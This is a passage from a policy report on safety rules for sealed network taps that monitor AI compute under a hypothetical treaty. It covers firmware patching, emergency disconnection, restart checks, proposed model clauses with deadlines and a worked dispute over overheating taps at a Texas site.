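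The power measurement matters because software can change how much heat a chip produces. A new hashing routine that raised the tap's consumption from 40 W to 48 W would increase the heat a sealed case has to shed by 20%. SLAC's rules on modified equipment do not mention firmware, so an operator should ask its own AHJ in advance how it treats updates.

The OPCW is strict even about small changes to inspection equipment. OPCW's *Information for National Authorities of States Parties on Approved Inspection Equipment* (2025) records that the Secretariat notified member states again about a plastic seal in August 2022 because the seal looked slightly different and the supplier had changed its name and address. Inspectors could use the new version a month later. The Secretariat also had to repeat a notification for a camera because the first one gave the wrong model.

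A month's notice is tolerable for a seal. The OPCW has issued 17 invitations to study new equipment since May 2020, about three a year. AI monitoring will probably need more, because Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

Security flaws cannot wait a month. Suppose researchers find a bug that lets an attacker forge a tap's hashes. The parties could release a fix within days if they have prepared for it:

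1. The maker designs the tap so that a hardware cut-off and power limiter protect it from overheating, whatever the firmware does. The laboratory records this at the first certification.
2. When a flaw appears, the maker gives both parties the corrected source code. Each compiles it separately, and they check that the results are identical.
3. Engineers load the fix onto a reference unit and measure its power draw and temperature.
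4. Both parties sign the update digitally, and the taps accept nothing without both signatures.
5. Engineers update two taps at each site, wait a day, and then update the rest. If each tap consists of three devices, they update one at a time while the other two keep recording.

A host could still stall by withholding its signature, so any link with an unpatched tap should shut down after the deadline. If the taps had fixed circuits, the parties would have to replace them all. In the earlier example, the 40 spares would have the same flaw, so replacing the taps would require a new production run.

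### Cutting the power and restoring it

Anyone on site, including a firefighter, may cut power to a monitoring device to prevent injury or fire, without asking the monitoring party. Drafters can model this rule on the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which lets the host country's emergency services assume they have consent to enter a consulate during a fire. Inspectors should normally ask the operator to open a breaker, following the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids inspectors to operate a facility (Verification Annex, Part II, paragraph 40).

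The operator records who cut the power, when, at which breaker and why, and photographs the breaker and the tap's seals as soon as it is safe. The monitoring party compares this record with the time of the power loss, which the tap logs while running on its internal battery, and with readings from a meter upstream. If the tap lost power ten minutes before the smoke alarm sounded, someone has to explain why.

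A burnt tap is evidence for both the safety laboratory and the treaty inspectors, so staff should leave it in place until both have seen it. If it is still a hazard, they should instead put it in a container that both parties seal, and nobody should open the container alone.

Under the OPCW regulations, inspection work affected by an accident cannot resume until the cause has been determined, and the inspectors should agree any changes to their procedures with the host. A host could use the investigation to delay the restart indefinitely, so an AI treaty needs to limit how long it can take.

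Before a device returns to service, a qualified electrician finds the cause of the incident and shows that the circuit is sound. The AHJ reinspects the wiring if the incident damaged it or local law requires an inspection. A tap that has been in water or heavy smoke should be replaced even if it seems to work, because residue can corrode its circuit boards much later. The monitoring party then checks the seals and repeats the secret packet test. The operator puts traffic back on the link only after both parties have signed the restart time.

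If a false alarm shut down a whole hall, all 40 taps would have to go through this process. One team, taking 15 minutes per tap, would need ten hours, while thousands of processors sat idle. The taps should therefore run the packet test automatically when they start, so that all 40 finish within minutes.

### Model clauses

These clauses are a synthesis of the practices above and not the text of any treaty. The deadlines are proposals, in calendar days.

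1. *Immediate danger.* Anyone at the site may disconnect a dangerous device. The operator phones the monitoring party's duty officer within one hour and sends a written record within 24 hours.
2. *No unmonitored traffic.* Within four hours, the operator switches off the affected link, moves its traffic to a monitored link or starts an agreed substitute measure. Links that carry fire alarms or cooling controls are exempt.
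3. *Refusal notice.* Within three days, the host's national office states the serial numbers, the clause and edition, the measurement, the result for comparable host equipment, and a proposed remedy. The notice applies only to units with the stated fault.
4. *Joint test.* Within seven days of the notice, both parties repeat the measurement on a disputed unit and a reference unit.
5. *Ruling.* Within seven days of the test, an engineer from an agreed laboratory in a third state decides whether the fault lies in the unit, the installation or the design, or whether the host has shown no fault.
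6. *Remedy.* The parties replace a faulty unit within two days, and the operator corrects a faulty installation within five. The maker has 45 days to submit a corrected design. If the host has shown no fault, its government secures approval within ten days or declares that it cannot, and the matter becomes a question of treaty compliance.
7. *Limit on stoppages.* If a fault in the monitoring party's design keeps a link off for 60 days, the monitoring party must accept a substitute measure that the engineer considers adequate.
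8. *Changes.* The maker gives 30 days' notice of ordinary changes and 72 hours' notice of urgent security fixes. A change that affects a safeguard always waits for the laboratory.
9. *Return to service.* The operator reports the cause of an emergency disconnection within seven days. The parties complete the restart checks within two days after the repair and any inspection that local law requires.

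An unfounded refusal would last at most 27 days before the government had to secure approval or admit that it could not.

### A disputed case

Suppose a technician at the Texas site measures 85°C on the case of a sealed tap wedged between two network switches in a 38°C hot aisle. The technician switches off that tap and five others mounted the same way, and the operator phones the duty officer 40 minutes later. Within four hours, the operator moves the six links' traffic to monitored links.

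On day 2, the national office sends the monitoring party a notice, citing the touch-temperature limits in IEC 62368-1 and asking it to remove all 40 taps. The notice contains measurements for only six taps, so under clause 3 the other 34 stay in service.

In the joint test on day 6, the disputed tap and the reference unit both reach about 50°C in an open slot and 84 to 86°C between the switches. A case 440 mm wide, 300 mm deep and 44 mm high has about 0.33 m² of surface. If it loses 10 W per square metre for each degree above the surrounding air, 40 W of heat makes it about 12°C hotter than the air, or 50°C in this aisle. With the top and bottom blocked, only 0.065 m² remains exposed, and the same calculation gives about 99°C. The measured temperature between the switches is lower because some heat escapes through the neighbouring cases.

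The operator's own switches stay cool in the same positions because they have fans, so comparing how the operator treats them with how it treats the taps is of little use. However, the repeatable test shows that the technician was right about the six taps and the national office was wrong about the other 34.

On day 11, the engineer rules that the taps were installed incorrectly, because their instructions require an empty slot above and below each one. The operator moves the six taps on day 13, and the city inspector, who had ordered them off, accepts the new positions. Both parties check the seals and run the packet test before traffic returns to the links.

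If the city had ordered all 40 taps off, the operator would have had to move or stop the traffic on all 40 links, which would have given it a strong commercial reason to give the inspector the test results quickly. A government determined to avoid monitoring could accept that disruption, but it would have to leave the links idle and declare in writing by day 27 that it could not keep its promise.
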